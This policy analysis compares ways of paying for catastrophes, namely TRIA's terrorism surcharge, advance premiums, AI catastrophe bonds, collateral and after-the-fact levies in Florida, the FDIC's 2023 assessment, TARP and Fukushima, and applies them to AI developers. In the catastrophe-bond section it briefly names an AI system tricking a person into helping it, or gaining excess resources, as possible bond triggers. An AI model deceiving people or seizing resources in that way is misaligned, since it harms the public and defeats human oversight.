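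Supporters care at least as much about prevention. If premiums depend on how a company behaves, a careless company pays more every year, even if it never has an accident. This advantage is probably small for terrorism but could be much larger for AI.

### Advance funding for terrorism insurance

When Congress extended TRIA in 2015, it asked GAO to examine other ways of paying for the program. GAO (2017) interviewed six insurers, four reinsurers and four state regulators, along with trade associations and federal officials. Those interviews give a good idea of the industry's concerns but not of how many companies share them.

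GAO considered two charges that the government could collect and three ways for insurers to set money aside themselves:

| Option | How it would work | Would the surcharge after an attack remain? |
|---|---|---|
| Premium-like charge | Insurers or policyholders pay the government each year toward its future losses | Not necessarily |
| Backstop charge | They pay a fee for the government's promise, without trying to cover its losses | Yes |
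| Loss reserves | Insurers record a liability for attacks that have not happened yet | Yes |
| Extra capital requirement | Regulators count terrorism risk when they decide how much capital an insurer needs | Yes |
| Segregated assets | Insurers put money in accounts that they can use only for terrorism losses | Yes |

A premium-like charge is better for raising enough money to cover losses, but a backstop charge is easier to run because nobody has to estimate those losses closely. Britain's terrorism insurance program was already paying the British Treasury a backstop charge each year in return for an unlimited line of credit.

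The three kinds of set-aside have technical problems. American accounting rules let insurers create a loss reserve only after an event happens. If Congress and the regulators allowed reserves before an event and made them tax-deductible, insurers might inflate them to cut their taxes. State regulators had already spent more than ten years developing a capital requirement for hurricanes and earthquakes, which are much easier to model than terrorism.

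GAO estimated what a premium-like charge might cost by looking at what reinsurers charged terrorism programs in other countries, which averaged about 2.5 percent of the amount covered each year. The US government could have had to pay at most about $65 billion in 2016, so at that rate the charge would have been about $1.6 billion a year.

The effect on customers would depend heavily on who paid. GAO modelled two ways insurers might respond. They could add a fixed percentage to their prices, or raise prices further to make up for the customers they lost.

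| Who pays the charge | Price rise, fixed percentage | Fall in customers | Price rise, making up for lost customers | Fall in customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with property and casualty insurance | 0.3 percent | 0.2 percent | 0.8 percent | 0.5 percent |
| Everyone with insurance in TRIA's lines | 0.8 percent | 0.5 percent | 2.1 percent | 1.3 percent |
| Only those who buy terrorism cover | 16 percent | 10 percent | 43 percent | 27 percent |

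These are rough estimates, and the largest falls are probably overstated because many lenders and state laws require businesses to keep terrorism cover. They still suggest that charging only the people who benefit, though fairer, could lead many of them to drop their cover. A charge on everyone costs each customer little but, like TRIA's surcharge, also falls on businesses without terrorism cover.

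GAO used the same $1.6 billion to estimate the subsidy in the current system. Policyholders and insurers would get free cover worth up to that much each year if nobody expected the Treasury to recover any of its payments, but the subsidy would be zero if everyone expected full repayment. An advance charge at the market price would remove most of this uncertainty, because the government would sell its cover instead of promising to collect later.

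The industry was not enthusiastic about an advance charge. Some of the people GAO interviewed thought that a charge high enough to cover the federal share would be too expensive for customers. Two insurers preferred the existing surcharge because it needs the least administration. Treasury officials estimated that an advance charge would require 15 to 20 more full-time staff, which is a small cost compared with $1.6 billion a year.

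Three insurers told GAO that precautions could cost more than they saved, which supports Heck's view that charging building owners more would do little to prevent attacks. One insurer did consider guards, fences and intrusion detectors when deciding whether to accept a customer, so owners' precautions matter somewhat even for terrorism. But a building owner has far less control over terrorists than an AI developer has over its own models.

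Congress has recently shown little interest in the idea. In January 2026, Representative John Rose proposed an amendment to the House bill that would have required a study of charging insurers an annual participation fee. The House Financial Services Committee rejected it 49 to 2, according to its report on the bill, *TRIA Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026).

The vote is weaker evidence of members' views on the fee than its margin implies, because Rose's amendment would also have shortened the extension from seven years to five, cut the federal share of losses from 80 to 70 percent and raised the program trigger to $250 million. A member who wanted the study could have had good reason to vote against the rest. Still, the committee approved the bill itself by 51 votes to 2 on the same day, so members saw no urgent need to change how the program raises money.

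### Why the price has to depend on conduct

In the earlier example, a safety measure costing $40 million a year would halve the 1 percent yearly chance of a $20 billion accident. The developer's reason to adopt the measure depends on how it pays for accidents:

| How the developer pays | Average yearly saving from the safety measure |
|---|---|
| Only through a surcharge on all commercial policyholders afterwards | About $10,000 |
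| Only through a fixed fee in advance | 0 |
| From its own assets of $5 billion, until they run out | $25 million |
| Through a premium equal to its expected losses | $100 million |

The developer saves very little under the surcharge because it would owe only about $2.1 million of the total bill, and the measure lowers the chance of that bill by only half a percentage point. The surcharge rate is the same for careful and careless companies, so neither gains much by changing. Only the risk-based premium saves the developer more than the measure costs.

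The fixed fee performs worst, so collecting money early does not by itself make anyone safer. Trout makes this point about national compensation funds such as the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which gets most of its income from a fixed tax on each barrel of oil. An oil company pays the same tax per barrel whether or not it maintains its equipment. Trout thinks such funds create the worst moral hazard of any type of insurance and make sense only alongside strict regulation.

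Nuclear plant operators pay for private liability insurance in advance. American Nuclear Insurers, which sells it, employs nuclear engineers, regularly inspects plants, and adjusts each plant's premium according to what the inspectors find. However, the Three Mile Island accident happened while this kind of insurance was in place, and Trout accepts that it is hard to know how many accidents the insurer has prevented.

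A risk-based premium works only if the insurer can see whether a developer has taken a precaution and has some idea of how much it helps. If the insurer charges every developer the same because it cannot tell them apart, the premium becomes another fixed fee.

### When insurance makes an industry safer

Insurance creates moral hazard, but it can also make a company more careful, because the insurer wants to avoid claims. Insurers can inspect their customers, refuse to cover the riskiest ones, make precautions a condition of cover, leave customers with part of each loss and pay for safety research. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout tries to determine when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

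Trout argues that insurers have little to improve if companies already take sensible precautions without insurance. Companies often fix small, frequent faults in their products to keep customers and protect their reputations. He expects them to have a much weaker incentive to prevent rare catastrophes that hurt people who are not their customers.

He finds several reasons to expect AI developers to neglect such catastrophes. They are racing for a market that their leaders believe will be enormous. Many are young companies, whose founders tend to be optimistic and comfortable with risk. Managers may hold their jobs for only a few years, so they may not worry about a disaster expected once in a century. A premium makes the company pay for that risk this year.

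Insurers still have to do the work. Trout draws on research into many kinds of insurance to identify the conditions that make success more or less likely:

| | Insurance is more likely to reduce harm | Insurance is less likely to reduce harm |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | Rare and very large | Small and frequent |
| Customers | A few large companies | Many consumers or small businesses |
| Insurer | A mutual or a specialist | A general insurer competing for new business |
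| Liability | Clear and strict | Open to legal argument |
| Delay before harm appears | Short | Many years |
| Cause | Accidents | Crime and deliberate misuse |

Pollution insurance fits this pattern. Studies suggest that it can reduce catastrophic pollution, such as leaks from storage tanks, but has a weak or even harmful effect on small, regular pollution. Monitoring in car insurance is more encouraging. One American study found that drivers who agreed to let their insurer monitor them became 30 percent safer.

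A liability insurer saves money when its customer avoids losing a lawsuit, even if the customer causes just as much harm. Some cyber insurers have therefore hired lawyers who help keep damaging information about a breach secret. Trout favours strict liability partly because it makes hiding evidence of carelessness less useful.

Asbestos shows the problem of delay. Workers breathed it in during the 1950s and 1960s, but the most expensive lawsuits came decades later. By then, raising a company's premium could not change what it had done, and some of the companies no longer existed.

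AI meets some of Trout's conditions, since it has only a few leading developers and their worst accidents could be very large. It doesn't meet others, because the technology changes quickly, courts have decided few relevant cases, and criminals may cause some of the greatest harm. Trout is therefore hopeful about insurance for catastrophic accidents, but his argument gives much less support for insurance against deliberate attacks.

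He also thinks the right kind of insurance will not appear unless the government requires it. Without a requirement, insurers would probably refuse to cover AI catastrophes, exclude most of them, or charge more than 10 percent of the maximum payout each year. Cyber insurance typically costs between 0.05 and 0.5 percent.

A badly designed insurance requirement could also fail. Suppose the government made thousands of AI companies each buy about $100 million of cover for a wide range of everyday harms, and allowed many exclusions. Insurers would compete for these customers and wait for claims to learn which risks were serious. That approach is tolerable when losses are small, but a catastrophe would do great damage before insurers learned from it.

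### Companies that expect a rescue

A developer might also take too little care because it expects the government to help after a disaster. Trout calls this charity hazard. Even without a bailout, the government might pay for the emergency response, compensate victims or give the developer generous loans and contracts to help it recover. Each of these would spare the developer a cost it had caused.

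Trout thinks that for this problem to arise in AI, the disaster must be serious enough for the government to step in, and the industry must be important enough for the government to protect. He thinks the catastrophes that experts fear already meet the first condition. The second seems increasingly likely to be met, because administrations of both parties have come to see AI as vital to national security and the economy.

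Governments find it hard to promise credibly not to rescue victims or an important industry, but they can charge for the rescue in advance. In an earlier paper, Trout proposed that the government sell developers cover for disasters too large for private insurers, at prices that reflect each developer's risk. These premiums would work partly as a tax on dangerous behaviour, and the government could spend the money on safety.

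TRIA's surcharge does not do this. Trout cites research that compared TRIA with similar programs in other wealthy countries and found signs of moral hazard among American insurers. He also credits TRIA with getting private insurers to cover more of the risk than they otherwise would, which leaves less for an improvised rescue to pay.

The government might not be generous to an AI developer. After the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill in 2010, the companies responsible relied on federal emergency services, but Trout's brief look at the case suggests they received little lasting charity. An angry public might demand new restrictions on AI companies instead of a bailout. The case for charging in advance is strongest if developers expect to be rescued, whether or not they are right.

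### How an AI catastrophe bond would work

Investors, rather than insurers, could supply the money. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes that developers use catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use to cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Reti could benefit from such a market because he runs a startup that measures AI risk.

The bond would work as follows:

1. The developer sets up a separate legal entity, called a special purpose vehicle, to issue the bond.
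2. Investors buy the bond. The vehicle keeps their money, called the principal, in safe assets that it can sell quickly.
3. The developer pays the investors a yearly fee, called the coupon.
4. If an event defined in the contract happens, the vehicle uses some or all of the principal to pay for the damage, and the investors lose that money.
5. If no such event happens before the bond ends, the investors get their principal back.

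Reti and Weil assume that investors would lose an average of 2 percent of the principal each year. Because nobody knows the true figure, investors would want a large reward for taking the risk. Reti and Weil estimate this reward at four to six times the expected loss, or 8 to 12 percent. The developer would therefore pay a coupon of 10 to 14 percent.

Suppose a developer issues a three-year bond for $400 million with a coupon of 12 percent, or $48 million a year. The event, if it happens, comes at the end of the second year and ends the bond. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars and leave out interest on the principal.

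| | No event | Event that costs 250 | Event that costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupons the developer pays | 144 | 96 | 96 |
| Bond pays toward the damage | 0 | 250 | 400 |
| Principal returned to investors | 400 | 150 | 0 |
| Investors' overall gain or loss | +144 | −154 | −304 |
| Damage that the bond does not cover | 0 | 0 | 600 |

The main advantage of collecting the money beforehand is that the vehicle can pay even if the accident destroys the developer, and no insurer has to raise the cash. The cover would still depend on the developer paying its coupons, so a struggling company might lose its protection shortly before an accident.

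A bond with a fixed coupon would create moral hazard, because investors would cover damage that the developer might otherwise have to pay for. Reti and Weil would address this by tying the coupon to a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score of each developer's safety practices. If a better score cut the coupon on the $400 million bond from 14 to 10 percent, the developer would save $16 million a year, so it would have a financial reason to make any improvement that earned the better score for less than that.

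The hardest part is defining the trigger, the event that makes investors lose their money. A court judgment against the developer would be an accurate trigger but could take years. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, would allow quick payment but might not match the real harm. A trigger based on total AI losses across the industry would avoid arguments about which developer was at fault, but careful developers' bonds would then pay for accidents caused by careless ones.

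Reti and Weil suggest paying out the money in two steps. A measurable event would move it into escrow, where a third party would hold it. Victims would receive it once a court confirmed that the developer was liable. This would protect the money from other uses, but victims would still have to wait for the court.

Readers of the article pointed out cases that would be hard to write into a contract, such as an AI system tricking a person into helping it, or systems from several developers causing damage together. One reader objected that the worst catastrophes might leave no courts or industry to settle the matter. Catastrophe bonds would be useless in that situation, as would every other way of paying for damage.

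Investors may also dislike the timing of their losses. A hurricane has little effect on the stock market, but a major AI disaster would probably reduce the value of AI companies. Investors who owned both the bonds and AI shares would lose on both at once. Some could protect themselves by betting against technology shares, but others would demand a higher coupon or decline to buy the bonds.

Reti and Weil argue that a lack of buyers would be useful information, because it could mean AI is more dangerous than developers or regulators think. It could also mean investors found the contract too vague. Regulators would need to know which was true before they treated weak demand as a warning.

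### Collateral and partly funded pools

The government could instead require each developer to provide collateral, such as cash or government bonds held in an account the developer could not use for anything else. The government would then not need to price the risk. The developer's own money would also remain at stake, so insurance would not weaken its incentive to prevent a catastrophe.

But collateral is expensive. A developer that put up $5 billion and could have earned four percentage points more by investing it elsewhere would forgo $200 million a year. This cost would be the same for careful and careless developers until an accident happened.

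Economists disagree about whether minimum asset requirements work better than compulsory insurance. Trout reports that asset requirements may be better when a company mainly controls how likely an accident is, and insurance when it mainly controls how bad the accident would be. He doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. That is only his intuition, but it is a reasonable warning against relying on money alone to change the behaviour of leaders who consider their race historic.

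A partly funded pool would collect some money in advance and some through a surcharge afterwards. GAO concluded that if Congress introduced a premium-like charge for terrorism but kept recoupment, the surcharge could make up any shortfall. House Financial Services Committee proposals in 2005 and 2014 would have had insurers put some of their terrorism premiums into special accounts. After an attack, insurers could use these accounts to pay claims if they had losses, or to pay the surcharge if they did not.

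For AI, developers could fund the pool and other businesses could cover only any shortfall. Suppose developers had paid in $500 million a year for five years before an accident led to the $9.6 billion federal payment in the earlier example. The pool's $2.5 billion would leave $7.1 billion to recover. At TRIA's 140 percent rate, policyholders would owe $9.94 billion instead of $13.44 billion. The bakery with $10,000 of yearly premiums would pay about $156 a year for two years instead of $210.

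Under this arrangement, the pool would not need to be large enough to cover every disaster. Developers would also have to contribute before the bakery did. But a flat fee would not encourage developers to be careful.

### Objections to paying in advance

Nobody has good data for setting the charge. GAO estimated that a charge on terrorism policies would raise their price by 33 percent if the government had to make its maximum payment once every 20 years, 13 percent if once every 50 years, and 7 percent if once every 100 years. There is little basis for choosing among these frequencies, and even less for estimating how often AI catastrophes would occur.

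Trout's review of past catastrophes offers a partial answer. Insurers have coped fairly well with dangers they knew about but could not measure precisely, such as nuclear accidents. They suffered most from dangers they had not considered, such as terrorism before September 2001 and the business closures of the COVID-19 pandemic. Insurers now at least know to consider AI catastrophes.

The premium also does not have to be exactly right to encourage safety. If inspectors can tell that one developer is more careful than another, they can charge the more careful one less, even if both premiums are too high or too low. But a premium that is too low will leave the fund short of money, and a flawed safety score could lead developers to concentrate on passing the audit rather than on being safe. Trout notes that insurers have sometimes encouraged this.

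Politics could distort the price as well. Trout cites the federal flood insurance program as evidence that governments struggle to charge premiums that match the risk. State regulators told GAO that prices high enough to be fair may conflict with keeping insurance affordable. AI developers could argue for a discount on similar grounds, and add that high premiums would help China. Catastrophe bonds would let investors set the price, but developers would still have a strong reason to lobby whoever ran the safety index.

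Money set aside for one disaster cannot pay for another. Insurers and regulators told GAO that special accounts for terrorism could leave an insurer less able to pay claims after a hurricane, which is much more common. Catastrophe bonds avoid this by using investors' money, but at a coupon of 12 percent, enough bonds to cover a $9.6 billion federal payment would cost developers about $1.15 billion a year.

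The sums available are also small compared with the cost of a catastrophe. GAO's terrorism charge would take about 40 years to raise the maximum federal payment of $65 billion, before counting interest. Reti and Weil estimate that five leading AI developers might at first spend a combined $50 million a year on coupons, enough to support $350 million to $500 million of bonds. They think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

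Ordinary insurance could provide more, but Trout estimates that any one company can buy at most about $20 billion of coverage. After a $100 billion catastrophe, someone would still have to pay the remaining $80 billion or so.

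## Whether governments collect the money after a disaster

If an advance fund runs out, the government has to pay first and collect later. Nobody has ever paid TRIA's surcharge, so evidence on whether governments do collect has to come from other cases. Florida charged policyholders for years after the hurricanes of 2004 and 2005, and American banks have been repaying the cost of two bank failures in March 2023. But Congress never passed the levy that President Obama proposed after the bank rescue of 2008, and Japan will probably need decades to recover what it advanced after the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011.

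### Florida's hurricane assessments

Eight major storms struck Florida in two years and left two public bodies short of money: the Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund (Cat Fund), which the state created to reinsure private insurers, and Citizens, the state-backed property insurer.

The Cat Fund ran out of cash after Hurricane Wilma in 2005 and had to borrow about $2.6 billion by selling bonds to pay what it owed insurers, according to Insurance Journal (2014). State law requires an assessment on policyholders whenever this happens, so insurers added a small percentage to their customers' bills, and that money repaid the bonds.

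The assessment applied to all property and casualty insurance in Florida except workers' compensation, accident and health, medical malpractice, and federal flood and crop policies, according to Insurance Journal's *Florida 1.3% Hurricane Tax to End in January* (2014). A renter who insured a car therefore helped pay for hurricane damage to other people's homes.

In April 2010, more than four years after Wilma, Florida's governor and two other state officials voted to issue up to $710 million of new bonds for the 2005 losses and to increase the assessment to repay them. PropertyCasualty360 (2010) reported that policyholders already paid about $60 a year and would pay an estimated $18 more from January 2011. That 30 percent increase would fit a rise from 1 percent of premium to the 1.3 percent Florida was charging when the assessment ended.

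Florida could have charged much more than 1.3 percent. The law capped emergency assessments at 6 percent of premium for one year's losses and 10 percent for losses from several years.

Citizens had a separate shortfall of $1.7 billion. It issued a ten-year bond for $1.38 billion and repaid it with its own assessment, which started at 1.4 percent in 2007 and fell to 1 percent in 2011. According to Insurance Journal (2015), all the state's property insurance policyholders paid this assessment, so customers of other insurers paid too. A homeowner who owed both assessments after the 2011 changes paid about 2.3 percent of premium, slightly more than the 2.1 percent a business would pay under TRIA after the $20 billion attack in the earlier example.

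The Cat Fund's assessment ended in January 2015 instead of 2016, and Citizens' ended in June 2015, two years before its bond was due. The state probably would have continued them if it had still needed money for the bonds, so it apparently collected everything it needed, about $4 billion plus interest.

Florida had some luck, because no hurricane made landfall there between Wilma and 2016. Another bad season could have forced the state to add new assessments to the old ones. The bonds probably also helped, because once investors had lent money against the assessment, the state could not cancel it without finding another way to repay them.

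### The special assessment on American banks

Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed within days of each other in March 2023. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures bank deposits up to $250,000, and most of the money at Silicon Valley Bank was above that limit. Officials feared that large depositors would withdraw their money from other banks too. On 12 March, the Treasury Secretary therefore invoked the systemic risk exception, a legal provision that let the FDIC protect every depositor at the two banks.

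The FDIC covered the cost from its Deposit Insurance Fund, which is funded by regular fees on banks and backed by the Treasury. The law then required it to recover the loss through one or more special assessments on banks, their holding companies or both. Congress did not need to vote again, and the FDIC could not forgive the debt. It could decide which banks paid, but it had to consider who had benefited from the rescue.

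The FDIC charged banks with many large depositors, since those depositors were the most likely to run. It took each banking organisation's uninsured deposits at the end of 2022, subtracted the first $5 billion and charged 0.0336 percent of the rest each quarter. A bank with $7.5 billion of uninsured deposits paid the charge on $2.5 billion, or $840,000 a quarter. Because the FDIC used a date before the failures, a bank could not reduce its bill by moving deposits afterwards. Banks could correct figures they had misreported, and the FDIC found that these corrections increased the total amount of deposits subject to the charge.

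Of almost 4,400 insured institutions, only 114 banking organisations had to pay, and mergers later reduced the number to 110. The first payment was due in June 2024, 15 months after the failures. The FDIC's *Special Assessment Collection* (2025), a rule from December of that year, gives the following amounts:

| Payments | Amount ($ billion) | Running total ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| First six quarters, collected by 30 September 2025 | 12.7 | 12.7 |
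| Seventh, due 30 December 2025 | 2.1 | 14.8 |
| Eighth, due 30 March 2026 | 1.9 | 16.7 |

By the end of September 2025, banks had paid 76 percent of the $16.7 billion that the FDIC then expected to lose. The FDIC expected to collect the rest in the last two payments, three years after the failures. *Bank Failures* (2026), a July briefing from the Congressional Research Service, still gives the loss as $16.7 billion.

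The FDIC had to adjust the bill as it sold the failed banks' assets. In March 2024 it estimated the recoverable loss at $19.2 billion and expected to need two more quarters of payments. The estimate then fell, and by late 2025 the original rate would have collected about $250 million too much, so the FDIC reduced the last quarter's rate to 0.0297 percent. It will also give banks credits against their regular fees if they have overpaid, or charge them once more if they have underpaid.

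A court case could produce such a credit. The trust that succeeded Silicon Valley Bank's parent company claimed $1.71 billion from the FDIC, which had included that amount in its estimated loss. In August 2026, a federal judge ruled that the trust could not pursue the claim because the parent was responsible for the bank's reckless investments (Stempel, 2026, *FDIC defeats $1.71 billion claim over Silicon Valley Bank collapse*). If the ruling becomes final, that estimate could fall by about a tenth. Surviving banks would then benefit from the FDIC's success in court, unlike policyholders under TRIA's formula.

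The banks could easily afford the assessment. FDIC-insured institutions together earned $90.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 (FDIC 2026), more than five times the total assessment.

But the banks that paid had not caused the loss. The Congressional Research Service points out that if all deposits had been insured from the start, Silicon Valley Bank and Signature would have contributed to the cost before they failed. Because uninsured deposits were protected only after the two banks failed, the cost shifted to banks that survived. Friedman's proposal for AI developers would shift costs in much the same way.

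The systemic risk exception has not always led to a special assessment, partly because even a firm duty to recover losses can depend on how officials define a loss. The government invoked the exception six times between 2008 and 2023, and the FDIC lost money in two of those cases. The first loss came from a crisis program that guaranteed large accounts used mainly by businesses and local governments. The FDIC counted that program together with a profitable one that guaranteed banks' debts, so it found no overall loss to recover.

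### The levy Congress never passed

In October 2008, during the financial crisis, Congress created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP). The Treasury eventually spent $443.5 billion under it to support banks, the insurer AIG, car companies and homeowners with mortgages.

The law's recoupment clause, now section 5239 of title 12 of the U.S. Code, required the director of the White House budget office to report how much the program had gained or lost five years after the law passed. If there was a shortfall, the President "shall submit a legislative proposal" to recover it from the financial industry. The clause gave nobody the power to collect the money, and it left the rate, the payers and the deadline for a later Congress to settle.

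President Obama acted more than three years early. In January 2010, the administration proposed a yearly fee of about 0.15 percent on the riskier debts of financial firms with more than $50 billion in assets. The Treasury Department's *Financial Crisis Responsibility Fee*, a fact sheet on the plan, defined those debts as a firm's assets minus its core capital and the deposits on which it already paid FDIC fees. Insurers could also subtract some of their policy reserves. The formula for a bank was:

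Fee = 0.0015 × (assets − core capital − FDIC-assessed deposits)

A bank with $1 trillion in assets, $80 billion in core capital and $400 billion in assessed deposits would have paid $780 million a year, because the fee applied to the remaining $520 billion. About 60 bank holding and insurance companies were above the size threshold, according to preliminary estimates in the Congressional Budget Office's *Information on the President's Proposal for a Financial Crisis Responsibility Fee*.

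The Treasury expected the fee to raise $90 billion over ten years and $117 billion, its estimate of TARP's total cost at the time, over about 12. The fee would have continued until the industry had repaid the full cost.

The proposed fee would have averaged $9 billion a year for at least ten years. The FDIC's special assessment on banks after the 2023 failures raised a similar amount, about $8.4 billion a year, but it was due to last only two years, and the FDIC already had the power to impose it.

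*Obama's "Financial Crisis Responsibility Fee"*, John's article for the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued that the fee would discourage lending and make it harder for banks to rebuild capital after their losses. The fee would also apply whether or not a firm was making a profit. CBO said that customers, employees and investors would ultimately share the cost, though it could not say in what proportions.

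Congress never enacted the fee, and the votes on a smaller levy that summer help explain why. While negotiating the final version of the Dodd-Frank Act, a large reform of financial regulation, members of the House and Senate added a charge of up to $19 billion on big financial firms and hedge funds to cover the bill's cost. Regulators would have divided the charge among the firms according to risk, using 13 factors that included debt, links to other firms and importance as a lender.

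*Title XVI*, a 2011 article in the Review of Banking & Financial Law, describes the opposition to the charge. Critics complained that the risk factors were vague and gave regulators too much discretion. Hedge funds said they should not have to pay for a crisis that banks had caused. Senator Scott Brown, a Republican whose vote the bill needed, called the charge a tax that banks would pass on to consumers and small businesses, and withdrew his support. Two other Republicans also withdrew theirs, and the bill lost another vote when Senator Robert Byrd died.

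Supporters needed 60 votes in the Senate and no longer had them. The negotiators had announced their agreement on 25 June, but on 29 June they reopened their meeting and removed the charge, according to PBS NewsHour's *Democrats Adjust Financial Reform Bill in Bid to Pick Up Votes* (2010). In its place, they ended new TARP commitments early and raised the minimum size of the Deposit Insurance Fund. The three Republicans then voted for the bill, and it passed the Senate with 60 votes.

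This levy was separate from Obama's, so it is only indirect evidence of why his failed. But his larger fee would have faced many of the same objections, and a Senate that could not keep a $19 billion charge was unlikely to accept a $90 billion one.

The administration proposed the fee again in its 2013 budget, this time at $61 billion (MNI 2012). By then the case for it was weaker because TARP was costing much less than officials had feared. The Treasury had projected a cost of $341 billion in August 2009. The Office of Management and Budget's *Financial Stabilization Efforts and Their Budgetary Effects*, part of the 2015 budget, lowered the estimate to $39.0 billion, and GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2023) put the final cost at $31.1 billion.

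Repayments, share sales, dividends and interest returned about 93 percent of what the Treasury spent. Taxpayers bore the rest, and the levy recovered none of it.

The banks also had a reasonable argument that the remaining loss was not theirs. About 70 percent of TARP's spending supported financial institutions, and that part earned the government a net gain, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Final Report on the Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2024). The largest cost came from helping people with their mortgages. Obama answered that many large firms had helped cause the crisis and all of them had benefited when the government stopped it. Charging them for that reason may have been fair, but it was harder to defend than charging a bank for its own unpaid loan.

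### Tepco after Fukushima

An AI catastrophe that ruins and discredits the company responsible would be more like Fukushima than like Florida's hurricanes or the bank failures of 2023. Florida's policyholders did not cause the hurricanes, and the two banks that failed were small compared with the industry that repaid their losses.

In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Tokyo Electric Power Company's (Tepco's) Fukushima Daiichi plant. Japanese law made Tepco liable without limit for damage to the public, even if it had not been careless, but only required it to arrange ¥120 billion of financial security for the plant (about $0.8 billion at 150 yen to the dollar). In December 2023, the government estimated that compensation alone would cost ¥9.2 trillion, about 77 times the required security.

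Tepco could not pay that without going bankrupt. Bankruptcy would have left victims competing with Tepco's other creditors and might have disrupted Tokyo's electricity supply. In August 2011, Japan's parliament instead created a public body to finance the compensation. The state gives this body bonds that can be exchanged for cash, and the body passes the cash to Tepco, which pays the victims.

The same law created two kinds of repayment. Every company with nuclear plants pays a general contribution each year, including those not involved in the accident. Tepco also owes a special contribution, but its size depends on how much the company can afford. In July 2012, the public body paid ¥1 trillion for new Tepco shares and took just over half of the voting rights.

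Over the following decade, the government repeatedly raised the limit on what it would advance. In December 2023 it increased the limit from ¥13.5 trillion to ¥15.4 trillion, or about $103 billion. Its plan divides the total cost of the accident as follows:

| Cost | Estimate in December 2023 (¥ trillion) | Who should pay |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | 9.2 | Tepco and other nuclear operators, with some money from electricity network charges |
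| Decontamination | 4.0 | The state, from profits on its Tepco shares |
| Interim storage of contaminated soil | 2.2 | Taxpayers, through the national energy budget |
| Decommissioning the plant | 8.0 | Tepco |

The ¥15.4 trillion limit covers the first three items.

From 2013, the operators' general contributions settled at about ¥163 billion a year, which brought in about ¥1.1 trillion over seven years. Tepco paid roughly a third of the annual amount, plus a special contribution that started at ¥50 billion. By the mid-2020s, the state had advanced more than ¥10 trillion and the operators had repaid less than half of it.

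The remaining debt of ¥9.2 trillion would take about 41 years to clear with general contributions of ¥163 billion a year and a charge on electricity network fees that raises ¥60 billion a year. The government introduced the charge in 2020 to cover past nuclear liabilities, and it should raise ¥2.4 trillion over 40 years. Tepco's special contributions would shorten the period, but they are smallest when the company is doing badly.

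The accident also made it harder for the payers to earn money. Tepco's other reactors stayed shut for more than a decade after 2012, so the company had to buy fuel to replace their output. Other operators had to close their reactors while regulators introduced stricter rules, and no reactor in Japan ran from September 2013 to August 2015. The operators could keep paying partly because regulators let them include the general contributions in the prices they charged households and businesses. Many of those customers could not easily do without electricity, and they could not easily switch suppliers before Japan opened the household market in 2016.

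Taxpayers carry much of the remaining risk. The state bought the shares for ¥1 trillion and would have to sell them for about ¥5 trillion to make the planned ¥4 trillion profit. If they sell for less, it will have to get the rest from operators, customers or taxpayers. The state also pays the interest on the money it borrows for the advances, so even full repayment would leave it with a loss.

Charging the industry after Fukushima partly worked. Victims received money that Tepco did not have, and the contributions have continued for years. But the government had to keep Tepco in business to collect from it, and the cost spread to people who had neither owned nor run the plant. Ownership gave the state a share of any recovery and some control over the company, neither of which TRIA provides.

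### What seems to have made the difference

The four cases differ in how the government could impose the charge, whom it could charge and how it covered the cost in the meantime:

| | Florida | Banks in 2023 | 2008 rescue | Fukushima |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did collection need a new law after the disaster? | No | No | Yes, and it never passed | Yes, and it passed within five months |
| How broad was the base? | Most property and casualty policies in the state | 114 banking organisations | About 60 large companies | Nuclear operators, then electricity customers more widely |
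| Did the payers survive? | Yes | Yes | Most large firms did | Tepco did only with state support |
| Could the state borrow against later payments? | Yes, through bonds | It used an existing fund with Treasury backing | It borrowed, but no levy secured the debt | It advanced money against future contributions |
| Share recovered through the charge | Apparently all | 76 percent by September 2025, with the rest due by March 2026 | None | A minority by the mid-2020s |

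A government may not collect the money even when the companies that would pay survive. Most of the largest American banks survived the 2008 crisis and could have paid the fee, but Congress did not impose it. A government can also recover the money without a broad base of payers, since 114 banking organisations repaid almost all of a $16.7 billion loss in about two years. A broad base probably matters more when the bill is large compared with the industry's income, as in Japan, where the government eventually sought money from electricity customers in general.

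Whether collection requires a new law seems more important. Florida's officials and the FDIC had the duty and power to collect, so an opponent would have had to persuade lawmakers to stop them. Supporters of the bank fee had to win a vote, and a few senators were enough to remove even the smaller charge.

Japan did pass a new law, but it created the contributions and the rescue together, so operators that wanted the state to keep the industry going had to accept the charge. The American banks, by contrast, already had their money when Congress considered the fee. A government that has to improvise a rescue is therefore better off settling the repayment terms before it pays.

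All these governments could raise cash quickly, so none had to wait for the levy before helping anyone. Borrowing also made Florida's levy harder to cancel, because bondholders had a claim on the assessment. The FDIC, meanwhile, had to restore a fund that protects every bank's depositors. Cancelling either charge would have created an immediate problem for somebody with influence. By contrast, when Congress declined to pass the bank fee, the loss became part of a much larger national debt.

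Four cases cannot establish any of this firmly. They are well-known examples rather than a random sample, and the record might look worse if it included levies that officials considered but never proposed. The two clear successes, Florida and the FDIC, both had automatic powers, solvent payers and charges that companies could add to existing bills, so it is impossible to tell how either would have done without one of these advantages. Florida also had a decade without hurricanes, and American banks were very profitable when their payments fell due.

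### How TRIA's two kinds of recoupment compare

Mandatory recoupment has most of the features of the successful cases. Like Florida's officials and the FDIC, the Treasury would have a duty to collect under rules already in place. The charge would be spread across many payers, most of whom would probably survive. These are good reasons to expect the Treasury to collect after a moderate attack, especially since the $13.44 billion due in the $20 billion example is less than banks had to pay after 2023.

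They give less reason to expect governments to collect the full amount after a larger disaster. The largest bill in the earlier examples was $45.74 billion, almost three times the special assessment, and policyholders could have less than two years to pay it.

TRIA also has no bondholders who could insist on the surcharge. The Treasury would fund the payments through ordinary borrowing, so if Congress cancelled the surcharge, taxpayers would absorb the loss and investors would still be repaid. Businesses far from the attack would feel that they had received little in return for the surcharge, whereas the large banks that paid the FDIC could see that the rescue had calmed their own depositors.

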